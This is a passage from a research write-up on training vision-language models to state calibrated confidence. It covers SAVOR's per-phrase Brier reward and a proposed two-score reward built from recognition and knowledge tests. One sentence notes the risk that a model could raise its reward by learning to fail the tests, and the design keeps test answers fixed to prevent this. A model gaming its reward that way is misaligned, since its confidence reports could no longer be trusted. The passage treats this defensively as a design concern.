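*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving each claim its own confidence score. The model states one confidence for the whole answer and one for each phrase that can be checked against the image, such as an object, a colour or a count. It is trained with GRPO, and part of the reward is a Brier score that compares each phrase's confidence with whether image annotations, detected text or simple automatic checks support the phrase. Unlike VL-Calibration's pseudo-label, this support label depends on whether the phrase is true.

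On a difficult set of questions about which objects are present, ECE for the whole answer was 0.085, compared with 0.272 for plain GRPO. All the calibration figures measure confidence in the whole answer, so they do not show whether the phrase scores are accurate.

SAVOR would also have no score for the claim that the moth lives in Europe and Asia, because the claim can't be checked against the image. When confidence in the answer falls below 50%, the system enlarges the part of the image that received the most attention and tries again. That may help when an object is small, but a clearer view of the moth would not give the model the missing fact about where it lives.

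### Turning test outcomes into training labels

Tests like these could supply the labels that two-score training lacks. The following design is inferred from the tests, and there is no evidence yet that it works.

A model could state one confidence $v$ that it has recognised the entity and another, $k$, that it knows the fact. Let $R$ be 1 if it passes the recognition test and $K$ be 1 if it answers correctly when told the name. The reward for the two scores would be

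$$-(v - R)^2 - (k - K)^2$$

This is a Brier score for each, so the best policy is to state the true probability of passing each test. Suppose the model recognises the moth but does not know where it lives. Stating 90% for recognition and 20% for knowledge gives a penalty of 0.05, while swapping the two numbers gives a penalty of 1.45. With the harmonic mean and a single label for the answer, both versions would get the same reward.

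Identifying reasoning errors requires a third version of the question that also supplies the fact. If the model makes only one kind of error, the three versions of the clock question would give these results.

| Version of the clock question | Misreads the clock | Wrong time difference | Adds instead of subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Tokyo time given in words | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
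| Tokyo time and time difference given | Right | Right | Wrong |

A model that misreads the clock and also has the wrong time difference would produce the results in the middle column, so the misreading would stay hidden. Asking separately what time the clock shows would reveal it.

As in Rewarding Doubt, the test answers should stay fixed while this reward trains the confidence, so that the model can't increase its reward by learning to fail the tests.

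A harder problem is that these labels describe a question rather than a reply. If the model recognises the moth in the test but calls it a different species in one of its eight rollouts, the recognition label for that rollout is still 1. Training on these labels would teach the model which images and facts it finds hard, which is the same weakness that the swap tests suggest in VL-Calibration's visual score. The recognition labels are fairly easy to fix. PopVQA and iNaturalist record what each image shows, so a program could label each reply by whether it names the right entity.

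Labels for knowledge would go out of date as training changed the model, so the program would have to repeat the tests. For the moth, that means four yes-or-no questions and one short factual question, which take little compute compared with eight long rollouts. Preparing the data would take more work, since every training question needs a version that names the entity, and multi-step questions need a version for each step.
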